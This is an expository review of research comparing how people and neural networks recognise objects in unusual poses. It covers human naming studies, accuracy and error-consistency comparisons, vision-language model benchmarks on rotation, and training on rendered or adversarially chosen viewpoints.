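Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, measured how long people take to name drawings of familiar things, turned in-plane in steps of 60 degrees. In one experiment, 12 students named 72 outline drawings. The first time they saw the drawings, they took about 280 milliseconds longer to name those turned 120 degrees than those shown upright. They made errors on 2.5 to 3.9 per cent of trials, with no clear relation to the angle.

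People named upside-down drawings faster than the trend up to 120 degrees would predict. One possible reason is that some objects, such as a television, look much the same either way up. The networks that Abbas and Deny tested also did better on upside-down objects than on objects lying on their sides.

With practice, people named turned drawings almost as quickly as upright ones, but only the drawings they had practised on. In another experiment, 36 students named one set of drawings five times and then named a new set. Turning the drawings delayed them as much with the new set as it had at the start. The students had therefore learned something about the first set of drawings, not a general skill for dealing with rotation. Networks are also poor at applying what they learn about rotation from one object to another, but the students could still name the new drawings at every angle, only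 more slowly.

Jolicoeur then asked whether mental rotation could cause the delay. He had other students decide whether each object would face left or right if it were upright, a task that psychologists think requires mental rotation. Between 0 and 120 degrees, the delay grew at the same rate in this task as in naming, so he suggested that people may also use mental rotation to name an object they are seeing for the first time.

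Later experiments count against this idea. In *The influence of perceived rotary motion on the recognition of rotated objects*, Jolicoeur, Corballis and Lawson (1998) had people watch a spinning wheel before each drawing, which makes a still picture seem to turn the other way. The illusion changed how long the left-right decision took, presumably by helping or hindering mental rotation. It had no detectable effect on naming, although people still named turned drawings more slowly than upright ones. The result was the same when the drawings actually rotated on the screen. The delay in naming may therefore come from another process that happens to take about as long.

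Rotation in depth also makes objects harder to name. Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur (2000) found this in *The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming* for foreshortened views, in which an object looks shorter because its length points partly towards the viewer.

### People and networks on the same pictures

People made few errors in these experiments, so their results are hard to compare with a network's accuracy. To make the comparison possible, Ollikka and colleagues gave people and networks the same pictures, but showed people each picture so briefly that they made many more errors.

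The 51 objects all had a clear upright position, and the team rendered them without a background. From the 180 random rotations of each object, they picked poses using the answers of EfficientNet (the Noisy Student network from Abbas and Deny's tests). The final set had 147 pictures:

- 51 of the objects upright
- 51 of the objects turned, in poses that EfficientNet labelled correctly
- 45 of the objects turned, in poses that EfficientNet mislabelled (it had made no errors on the other six objects)

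People chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would be right half the time. The wrong label was EfficientNet's answer if it had misclassified the picture, and usually its second choice if it had been right. For example, the labels for one turned forklift were "forklift" and "lawn mower".

Twenty-four people aged 19 to 54 took part. Twelve saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other twelve for 150. A flickering checkerboard, called a mask, then covered the screen for half a second to interrupt further processing of the picture. The two labels appeared after the mask, and people could take as long as they liked to answer. Afterwards they saw the same pictures again with no time limit, and took 2 seconds on average. Nobody saw the same object in more than one pose.

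The team gave the same choices to five vision networks (SWAG, ViT, Swin, BEiT and ConvNeXt) and seven vision-language models.

| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
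| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With unlimited time, people did as well on turned objects as on upright ones, while the vision networks lost more than 30 points. All five networks scored between 91 and 100 per cent on the same objects turned by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures did not cause this drop.

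The scores include lucky guesses. If people recognise a share r of the objects and guess on the rest, their accuracy is r + (1 − r)/2. On this assumption, they recognised about 40 per cent of the turned objects at 40 milliseconds, 77 per cent at 150 and 98 per cent with unlimited time.

People's score with unlimited time may be slightly too high, because they had already glimpsed the same pictures. Ollikka and colleagues expect this to have made little difference, since the task is so easy without a time limit, but they did not test people who hadn't already seen the pictures. The two labels were also visible from the start in this condition, so someone choosing between "stretcher" and "matchstick" could check the picture against each name in turn. The vision networks can't do this, because they compute their scores for all the labels without receiving the two options as input.

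The vision-language models receive the two names with each picture, which might partly explain why most of them did better than the vision networks. They may also have trained on more pictures of turned objects. The 3D models were available online, so Gemini could have trained on pictures of some of those objects. The developers had published too little about the training data for the team to tell.

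Some of these scores are less exact than they look. Claude 3 Opus scored below 50 per cent, but with 96 turned pictures that is within the range that guessing would produce. The team left out a few pictures for which Gemini refused to answer. Rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95 to 91 per cent on the poses that EfficientNet had mislabelled. Newer models have superseded all the chat models in the table.

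### Whether the choice of pictures was fair

Nearly half of the turned pictures were chosen because the neural network EfficientNet had failed on them. Other networks tend to fail on the same pictures, so this selection could make networks in general look worse than people. The five vision networks scored 54.2 per cent on these pictures, compared with 80.0 per cent on the turned pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly. People did about equally well on both groups.

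Ollikka and colleagues reply that their conclusion also holds for the pictures EfficientNet got right. People with unlimited time were almost always correct on these pictures, while SWAG, the best vision network overall, scored 82 per cent. This answers the objection about poses well, but a smaller problem with the labels remains. The wrong label was still one that EfficientNet had ranked highly, so other networks were probably more likely than people to choose it.

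The selection of poses matters more for the claim that people at 40 milliseconds do about as badly as networks. The team uses earlier work by Abbas and Deny to put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5 per cent. If failing poses made up 14.5 per cent of the turned pictures instead of nearly half, the five networks would average about 76 per cent (0.145 × 54.2 + 0.855 × 80.0), while people at 40 milliseconds would still score about 70 per cent. These networks would probably do better on an ordinary mixture of poses than people at 40 milliseconds, but worse than people at 150.

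A smaller study, which did not select pictures by a network's errors, supports the second half of that estimate. In *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024) showed 15 people rendered images of objects from 16 categories for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. The objects turned in depth, and people were more accurate than the networks at every stage of the rotation. Accuracy followed a similar curve for both and was lowest for views from unusual directions, such as above or below, but it fell less for people.

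### Error consistency

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on quite different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to find out whether they fail on the same ones. It is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of pictures on which the observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. The share on which they would agree by chance is c_exp. If their accuracies are p and q, and their errors are unrelated, then

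c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose a person and a network each label 60 of 100 pictures correctly. By chance, both would be right on 36 pictures and both wrong on 16, so the expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.52. If they actually agree on 76 pictures, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. κ would be 1 if they agreed on every picture and 0 if they agreed on only 52.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer a simple interpretation of these values. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if the remaining answers were independent. In the example, the network and the person agree as much as they would if the network had copied half of its answers from the person.

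The measure works badly when two observers differ in accuracy, because if they make very different numbers of errors, they can't make all the same ones. If one observer is always right, κ is 0 whatever the other does. People with unlimited time made almost no errors, so Ollikka and colleagues used the people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. Each of them had seen only a third of the turned pictures, so the team combined them into four groups of three that each covered the whole set once.

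The five networks' errors were significantly less consistent with people's errors than with one another's. For example, all five networks failed to recognise a forklift that all four groups of people identified correctly, and all five recognised a jellyfish that three of the four groups mistook for a lampshade. The groups of people differed more among themselves than the networks did.

Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people who see an object only briefly rely on its overall structure, while networks rely on details such as the pattern on a jellyfish. The explanation fits the examples they show, but they acknowledge that a proper test would have to vary texture and structure separately.

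The difference in error patterns is less certain than the reported significance implies. Klein and colleagues point out that the study gives no confidence intervals for κ. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, about ten times the number of turned pictures in the set. In their simulations, the 95 per cent interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. The significance test also treats 30 pairs of observers as independent, although the pairs come from only five networks and four groups of people. Combining three people into one observer may also have made people's errors look more varied than they are.

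Other experiments support the general pattern. Al-Tahan and colleagues, who used 1,280 trials per person, also found that errors were most consistent between networks, moderately consistent between people, and least consistent between networks and people. Geirhos and colleagues had found the same order with upright objects drawn as outlines or with swapped textures, where consistency between networks and people was close to zero. In *LAION-C* (2025), which used distorted pictures, consistency between networks and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

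The pattern may not hold for newer models or other tasks. On a test of visual grouping that does not involve unusual poses, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports values of 0.54 to 0.59 between people and the strongest frontier models, compared with 0.489 for an average pair of people.

### Why people need more time

The timing results show that people recognise turned objects better when they see them for longer, and that 150 milliseconds is enough for nearly all upright objects but not for all turned ones. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds is the best controlled because the procedure was otherwise the same, although different people took part.

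A single process that takes longer with difficult pictures could produce these results, so they do not show that the brain uses a special process for turned objects. Increasing the viewing time from 40 to 150 milliseconds raised accuracy by 18.6 points for turned objects and 7.8 points for upright ones, but accuracy on upright objects had little room to rise. After correcting for guessing, the longer view removed about 60 per cent of the failures on turned objects and about 80 per cent of those on upright ones. Viewing time also doesn't measure thinking time, because people could think about what they had glimpsed for as long as they wanted before answering.

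Ollikka and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including evidence accumulation. Coarse and fine features of a picture reach the visual parts of the brain at different times, and the signals are noisy, so a longer look provides more information and lets the noise average out. This would help with any difficult picture, whether or not the object is turned.

Another possible explanation is recurrent processing, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. The vision networks in the study are feed-forward: signals pass through the layers once in a fixed order, so longer viewing does not help them. In the brain, processing seems to be mainly feed-forward for about the first 80 milliseconds, and earlier research suggests that masks disrupt the recurrent processing that follows. This could explain why people did so much better at 150 milliseconds than at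 40. Recurrent circuits might also be how the brain accumulates evidence, so the two explanations are compatible.

Adding recurrent connections to a network does not necessarily make it behave like a person. Geirhos and colleagues tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network designed to resemble the primate visual system, and found that its errors were much like those of an ordinary ResNet-50. However, they did not test it on turned objects, and other forms of recurrence might work better.

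Eye movements are a third possible explanation. With more time, a person can look at one part of an object after another and combine what they see, with help from brain regions outside the visual system. Ollikka and colleagues note that these interactions probably begin at least 150 milliseconds after the first glance. That is too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, but they could explain the further rise from 88.4 to 98.9 per cent. Mental rotation, which *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) models in a network, could also explain that rise, as could checking the picture against the two visible labels.

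Recording where people look could help distinguish between these explanations. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compares models with more than 300 people and includes eye-tracking for some of its pictures, but the participants matched shapes instead of naming objects.

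## Larger training sets and vision-language models

Networks with larger training sets generally lost less accuracy on ObjectPose. Abbas and Deny found that networks trained only on the 1,000-label ImageNet had similarly low accuracy on unusual poses, while those trained on ImageNet-21K did better. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million extra pictures, had the smallest drop, 14.5 points. SWAG did no better, although it was trained on 3.6 billion pictures, 12 times as many.

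### Why the effect of data is hard to isolate

Unlike SWAG, Noisy Student trained on rotated copies of its pictures. This may have made up for its smaller training set, at least for views close to in-plane rotations.

Network size matters too. Noisy Student's smaller version, EfficientNet-B7, trained on the same 300 million pictures by the same method but has 66 million weights, compared with EfficientNet-L2's 480 million. It did only about as well on ObjectPose as many networks trained on ImageNet-21K, so a small network seems unable to make full use of a very large training set. But size doesn't explain SWAG's result, because SWAG has more weights than EfficientNet-L2.

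A third difference is fine-tuning, a final round of training on the task that the network will be tested on. Noisy Student and SWAG were both fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels. CLIP was not, and it scored lower on ObjectPose than its 400 million training pictures would suggest. Some of its errors may come from matching pictures to the exact wording of the labels. Abbas and Deny raised its accuracy slightly by rewording these labels to suggest that the object was in an unusual pose, without changing how CLIP processed the picture.

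Four networks did nearly as well on CO3D, the videos filmed by people walking around upright objects, as on ordinary photographs. They were two versions of CLIP, a SWAG transformer and the small Noisy Student network. A very large training set may therefore be enough for recognizing upright objects from all sides, even when it isn't enough for overturned ones.

Abbas and Deny compared networks that other groups had already trained, so they could not measure the effect of the amount of data alone. That would require training the same network several times on random samples of different sizes from one collection, with the same augmentation and fine-tuning.

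Newer models have the same problem. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, a Google model trained on pictures with text, are more accurate on ObjectNet than ViT-22B, the strongest network trained on labelled pictures. ViT-22B has 22 billion weights and is one of several networks trained on 3 to 4 billion pictures. Learning from text may therefore help as much as adding weights, but the models also differ in their training pictures and methods.

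### Three different abilities

A chat model shown a photograph of a school bus on its side might name the bus, report that it has rolled by 90 degrees, or describe what the picture would show if someone set the bus upright. Most rotation tests of recent models measure whether they can report the rotation or describe the upright scene, so the models' poor results don't show that they can't recognise turned objects.

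Naming an object and reporting its orientation have opposite requirements. A perfectly invariant network would label a bus correctly in every pose but have no information about which way up it was.

### Naming a turned object

Gemini 1.5 came close to human accuracy when Ollikka and colleagues tested it on turned objects in 2024. Later object-naming tests more often turn the photograph than the object, which makes them easier in some ways.

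Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Qwen models on pictures from seven categories, such as dogs, guitars and houses. They turned each picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked the model to choose the right name from the seven. All six models scored 100 per cent on photographs and 94.5 to 97.5 per cent on sketches. However, each model also received the upright picture, so it could have named the object without using the turned one.

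Even without an upright copy, a model can still use clues from the background when a whole photograph is turned. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from ImageNet photographs and filled the gaps to match the surroundings. Six representative classifiers still chose the missing object's label, out of a thousand possible labels, for 13.3 per cent of the pictures. When the researchers pasted objects onto other backgrounds, all 35 models tested lost accuracy as the background became less related to the object, with total drops of about 9 to 19 points. The models included CLIP, so training on text does not remove this dependence.

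In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) flipped pictures upside down and asked nine open models questions about them. The models, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, answered 85 to 91 per cent of the questions correctly with the original pictures. The flip lowered their accuracy by 10.3 points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6.

Much of the 10.3-point loss from the upside-down flip may have nothing to do with unusual orientation. The questions test many skills besides naming objects, and a flip also mirrors any writing and can change the right answer to a question about position. Flipping the pictures from left to right lowered the score by 6.9 points, even though most objects look just as ordinary in a mirror.

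*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (Mithila, 2026), a master's thesis, reports that Gemma 3 mistook an elderly man in a rotated portrait for an animal. The thesis describes only a few pictures, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

The closest test of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 involves segmentation, in which a program assigns a category to every pixel. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) used photographs of 15 kinds of object, including sofas, sinks and toy cows, taken from camera angles up to 90 degrees apart. They stored a model's features for some views and labelled each part of a new view according to the most similar stored features. The score for each category is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap,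 divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is perfect.

| Model | Stored views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees | Stored view at 0 degrees only |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

DINOv3's score dropped little when it had only one stored view. SigLIP 2 did much worse, but its score was already low when similar views were available, so its main difficulty was labelling small regions rather than handling the angle. Its good results on ObjectNet show that it can name whole objects well.

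There seems to be no published test of how well GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, the leading models of late 2026, name overturned objects. Given the earlier results, they probably recognise most common objects in most poses, but the number of poses they still fail on is unknown.

### Reporting how an object is turned

*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 vision-language models can tell how far an object has turned between two photographs. It used OR-Bench, a set of 2,109 questions from October 2026. The pictures show 73 products on a turntable, photographed every 5 degrees. The researchers left out products that look similar from several sides.

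| Task | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Choose the exact angle from a list | 21.7% | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Choose the view that a given turn would produce | 29.8% | 37.5% | 87.2% |

The first task is easy because any clear difference between the two pictures reveals the answer. Guessing would be right a third of the time on the second task, so the average model did little better than chance. People also found the exact angle hard, but their wrong answers were usually close, such as 30 degrees instead of 45.

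The models made a different kind of error. Wang, Cai and colleagues found that three open models chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees in 92 to nearly 100 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed the pictures and left only the question, the models still chose one of these angles at least 97.5 per cent of the time. The models could tell whether something had been turned, but beyond that they mostly fell back on angles that are common in text.

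The models' internal features nevertheless contained more information about the turn than the models used in their answers. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier to predict from these features whether a turn was small, medium or large. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 28 to 30 on average across layers of the part that processes pictures. With three possible answers, a score of 30 corresponds to 53 per cent correct. A similar classifier, trained on the features the model uses to produce its answer, scored 17 to 19 points higher than the answers themselves.

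Wang, Cai and colleagues then built a small decoder, RotationCue, that estimates rotation from a model's features and gives the estimate back to the model as text. It raised the average score across all eight OR-Bench tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points in the three models they tested, without changing the models' weights. The models had therefore failed partly because they did not use visual information already present in their features.

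None of this measures recognition of unusual poses. The products turned only about a vertical axis, so they stayed upright, and no question required knowing their names.

Qiu and colleagues tested models on in-plane rotation by showing them two pictures and asking whether rotating the first could produce the second. On photographs, GPT-5.2 was correct 99.5 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7 per cent and Qwen3-VL-8B 50.3 per cent. The Qwen model scored near 50 per cent because it output "no" for almost every pair, which made it right about all the pairs that did not match but only about 0.5 per cent of those that did.

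GPT-5.2 did worse on letters than on photographs, recognising 53 per cent of the matching pairs of printed Latin letters. Qiu and colleagues argue that models recognise what a picture shows and use this as a shortcut instead of comparing shapes. If so, models should do worse on unfamiliar scripts, but the results do not clearly show this. On a collection of 50 scripts, ranging from Latin and Greek to rare ones, GPT-5.2 recognised 70 per cent of the matching pairs. It also made more false matches there, so its overall accuracy was 76 per cent, close to the 74 per cent it reached on printed Latin letters. The letters were turned by 10 to 90 degrees and the photographs by 90, 180 or 270, so the comparison between them is uncertain too.

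The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 recognised 85 per cent of the matching pairs of Malayalam letters when the prompt included two worked examples, compared with 34 per cent without them. Its false matches rose only from 6 to 9 per cent, so some of its apparent inability to compare turned letters was a bias towards answering "no".

In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) looked for information about pose in networks' features, without asking the networks questions. They tested 31 versions of networks such as DINOv3, DINOv2 and CLIP on 125 objects. They rendered 162 views of each object and ranked them by how closely their features matched those of a photograph or another rendering. A network does well if the highest-ranked views show the object in nearly the same orientation as in that image. For symmetrical objects, orientations that look the same count as equal.

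The features of all the main types of network contained information about pose, although nobody had trained the networks to predict it. Size was a poor indication of how much information they contained. For example, the smallest DINOv3, with 21 million weights, did better on photographs than the largest DINOv2, with 1.1 billion. On renderings, the information was strongest in the middle layers, which suggests that later layers discard some of it.

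PoseBench shows that these networks are not fully invariant, at least in the layers that Yeasmin and colleagues tested. A perfectly invariant network would give all 162 views the same features and rank them no better than chance. A network's score, whether high or low, doesn't indicate whether it can name turned objects.

### Predicting the view after a turn

The June 2026 benchmark RotOutBench tests whether models can work out what an object or a piece of writing would look like upside down. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, used 342 short strings of characters that remain readable after a 180-degree turn. For example, "M6" reads "9W" upside down, because the turn changes each character and reverses their order.

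Of the nine open models tested, MiniCPM-V-4.5 was the best at prediction. It correctly read 95 per cent of the original strings and 96 per cent of the turned ones, but it correctly predicted only 6.14 per cent of the turned strings from the originals. Rewording the question did not help.

The high score for reading turned strings is weak evidence about unusual orientations, though, because "9W" is an ordinary upright string. Models that received the strings only as text also had great difficulty predicting the result, so the low score for prediction isn't a purely visual failure either.

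The benchmark's 68 pairs of pictures are closer to object recognition. Each picture shows one thing one way up and something else when turned, like a drawing of a face that becomes another face. The models interpreted 56 to 75 per cent of the originals and 41 to 59 per cent of the turned versions correctly. From the originals alone, they predicted what the turned versions would show only 9 to 26 per cent of the time. The drop of 12 to 19 points from the original to the turned pictures may mean that orientation matters, or only that the second interpretation is usually less obvious.

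Models are similarly poor at working out what another person would see. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to report how a string would look to a toy-like monkey elsewhere in the scene. The 103 models averaged 8.96 per cent, and the best scored 33.9 per cent. Three quarters of all answers repeated the string as it looked from the camera, so the models had evidently read the string and failed at a later step.

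### Tests of basic perception

In 2024, commercial vision-language models could recognise a bus but could not reliably tell which of two lines was longer, which people who can recognise a bus can normally do. Between August and November of that year, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 51 vision tests, 29 of them from sets that clinicians use with patients. Their study, *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

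The models slightly outperformed people on average on object recognition tests, and recognised objects well from different 3D viewpoints. They did far worse at comparing the lengths or orientations of lines, matching unfamiliar shapes and separating overlapping ones. On 50 of the tests, the researchers could compare each model with the normal variation among healthy adults. GPT-4o and Claude scored more than two standard deviations below the human average on 18 of these tests, and Gemini on 16. Clinicians would treat a score that low as an impairment.

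Captions on the internet may explain the difference. Storrs notes in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* that training data contain many named objects but fewer descriptions of the exact size, shape and position of lines. Similarly, the caption of a crash photograph is likely to mention the bus but not its angle of roll. A model trained on captions should therefore learn to name turned objects before it learns to measure their rotation, which is the pattern in the 2026 tests.

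Some tests showed familiar objects rotated, broken into fragments or partly displaced. Tangtartharakul and Storrs think these changes made the objects harder for the models to name, but they did not isolate the effect of rotation. Some of the clinical tests had only five questions, so individual scores are imprecise.

Current models are much better at simple visual questions, but perception is still their main weakness on these questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, arranged in groups of four similar questions. The last two columns of the table give the share of groups in which a model would answer all four questions correctly on four tries each.

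| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly, it would get all 16 answers right only 70 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher because its errors are concentrated in a few questions, which it gets wrong almost every time.

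The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on one try. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting (23 per cent). That 73 per cent share partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58 per cent of them came with a picture and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Individual people correctly answered 90.8 per cent of the questions they received.

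When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score for answering all 16 correctly rose by only 3.1 points on vision questions, compared with 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic questions. People, by contrast, recognised turned objects much better when they could look for longer. The exam has no category for turned objects, so extra reasoning might still help models recognise them.

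*HumanSightBench* (2026), also from November, has harder questions. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the results, all eight models had failed the same 461 of the 2,876 questions in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra now has the best score, alone or tied, in 14 of the 21 abilities tested, and Qwen 3.8 Max in 7. The best score for reading text in pictures is still 45.3 per cent. These errors show gaps in the models' vision, but a model that miscounts coffee mugs may have no trouble recognising a mug on its side.

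### Invariance or more familiar views

A model could recognise turned objects because it has learned how rotation changes the appearance of any object, or because its training set contained similar views of the same kinds of object. Either would let it score well on common objects, but only the first would let it recognise an object in a pose unlike any it had seen for that kind of object.

Larger datasets include more unusual views even if photographers' habits stay the same. If one school bus photograph in a thousand shows the bus on its side, ImageNet would have 1.3 such pictures on average. SWAG's training set is about 2,800 times larger, so with the same proportion of buses it would have about 3,700. With that many examples, the network could learn an overturned bus as another familiar view. A rarer object in a rarer pose could still be missing, which would explain why larger training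 sets reduced the accuracy drop but didn't eliminate it.

High accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has learned a general rule for rotation or is relying on similar angles it saw in training. Perin and Deny's networks, for example, recognised digits at an angle missing from their training data by relying on nearby angles.

Some evidence suggests that networks can learn more than a collection of familiar views. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* reports results for VGGT, a network trained on several views of each scene, on a task of picking out the picture that showed a different object from the rest. VGGT scored 83.0 per cent and people scored 78.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the objects were computer-generated abstract shapes, which were unlikely to have been in VGGT's training data. But the task was to match shapes rather than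 name them, and VGGT is trained differently from a chat model, so the result doesn't show how Gemini or GPT recognise a turned bus.

Settling the question for those models requires knowing what they trained on. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training pictures, so outsiders cannot count how many show overturned buses or check whether a test's 3D models were among them. A secret test set of newly made 3D models would rule out memorised pictures, but not the possibility that the training pictures showed similar views, because a new 3D model of a bus on its side still resembles photographs of other buses on their sides.

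A better test would use invented kinds of object. Researchers could teach a model their names from upright pictures only, then show them in other poses. An invariant model would recognise them as well as it recognises an overturned bus, while a model that relied on familiar views would do much worse. Success would be harder to interpret if the invented objects shared parts with familiar ones, since Cooper and colleagues found that recognition of new orientations may depend on features shared between objects.

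## Training on more views

Researchers have tried to supply the views that training photographs lack. For in-plane rotation, editing the existing photographs is enough. To turn a picture anticlockwise by an angle θ, a program fills each position (x, y) in the new picture, measured from the centre, with the colour at this position in the old one:

(x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ)

Rotating a training photograph by a quarter turn only rearranges its pixels. At most other angles, the new pixels fall between the old ones, so the program blends the nearest old pixels to fill each new one. Some new pixels fall outside the original picture, and a 45-degree turn leaves about 17 per cent of a square frame to be filled with grey or black. The program can choose a new angle each time it uses a photograph, with almost no extra computation.

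Rotating a photo of the side of a bus can't produce a view of its underside, so rotation augmentation helps mainly with in-plane rotation, as Siddiqui and colleagues found with their wire figures. The background rotates too, so the network trains on images in which both the bus and the road are sideways.

### Where unseen views come from

A 3D model can provide any view, including one from below, but good models are expensive and the renderings may look artificial. Video of real objects looks natural, and each frame shows a slightly different view. However, the objects are usually upright, so these videos don't usually show the underside either.

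Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, used a third source, the neural radiance field. This is a small network that stores a colour and a density for every point in space. To compute a pixel, a program follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours it meets:

pixel = Σₘ Tₘ αₘ cₘ

Here cₘ is the colour at the m-th point, αₘ is how opaque that point is, and Tₘ is the share of light that gets past the points in front of it. Suppose a ray meets a half-transparent curtain of brightness 0.8 and then a solid wall of brightness 0.2. The pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.5. Training adjusts the stored values until the computed pixels match a set of photographs of the object. The field can then produce views between the photographs, but the photographs don't determine the colours of surfaces they don't show.

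An image generator can fill in a surface that the photos don't show, such as the underside of a bus. *UnCommon Objects in 3D* (2025) describes generators that take one or a few views of an object and produce others, inventing the missing details from statistical patterns in their training data. The underside would be a guess based on other objects. A plausible guess may be enough to train a classifier, but a wrong one teaches it something false about buses.

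### The 2018 retraining test

Alcorn and colleagues tested whether training on misclassified poses would fix the errors. For each of their 30 objects, they took 1,300 pictures that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. They added these to ImageNet under 30 new labels, one per object, and trained an AlexNet on the combined set. They counted an answer as correct if it was either the object's ImageNet label or its new one.

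They then tested the network on a million random poses of each training object and on random poses of seven held-out objects from the same classes as seven of the training objects.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors on the 7 held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Errors with high confidence, training objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Errors with high confidence, held-out objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

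All entries are medians over the objects. AlexNet can recognise a given 3D model in nearly any pose, including poses not among the 1,300 training pictures. Very little of this ability carried over to a different 3D model of the same kind of object.

Even the small gain on held-out objects, from 0.19 to 10.8 per cent correct, may be partly due to the test's design. The added pictures all had the same plain grey background, and Alcorn and colleagues suspect that the network used this background to distinguish them from ordinary photographs. The network could then have excluded the thousand original labels, and guessing at random among the 30 new ones would be right 3.3 per cent of the time.

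Training on more views could still help, despite the poor result on held-out objects. The network had only one 3D model per class, and 1,300 pictures of one school bus don't show which features all school buses share. The network may have learned the paint and proportions of that bus, then failed on another because it looked different, whatever its pose. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that many more 3D objects might help, but they could not test this because no large public collection of high-quality 3D models existed.

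### Training on the hardest viewpoints

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, trained on nine objects per class instead of one. They collected 1,000 3D models, ten for each of 100 ImageNet categories, and held out one per category for testing. They also kept searching for new failures as the network improved, whereas Alcorn and colleagues had used a fixed set of failing poses.

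The aim is to find weights W that solve

min over W of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E[L(f_W(R(v)), yᵢ)] + λH(pᵢ) }

For each object i, pᵢ is a probability distribution over viewpoints v, R(v) is the picture from that viewpoint, yᵢ is the correct label and L is the loss. E is the average over viewpoints drawn from pᵢ. The inner max searches for a distribution of viewpoints on which the network does badly, and the outer min changes the weights so that the network does better on those viewpoints. H is the entropy, which is larger when pᵢ is more spread out. Including it with a small weight, λ = 0.01, makes the search less likely to settle on a single bad view.

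The inner search began as *ViewFool*, which used a radiance field for each object and a single bell-shaped distribution of viewpoints. The loss usually has several separate peaks, and one bell curve covers only one of them, so a network trained on that peak can still fail at the others. Ruan and colleagues therefore combined 15 bell curves. In each round, their search draws 100 viewpoints, renders them, and shifts the curves towards those with a high loss. At the start of training it runs for 50 rounds, rendering 5,000 pictures per object.

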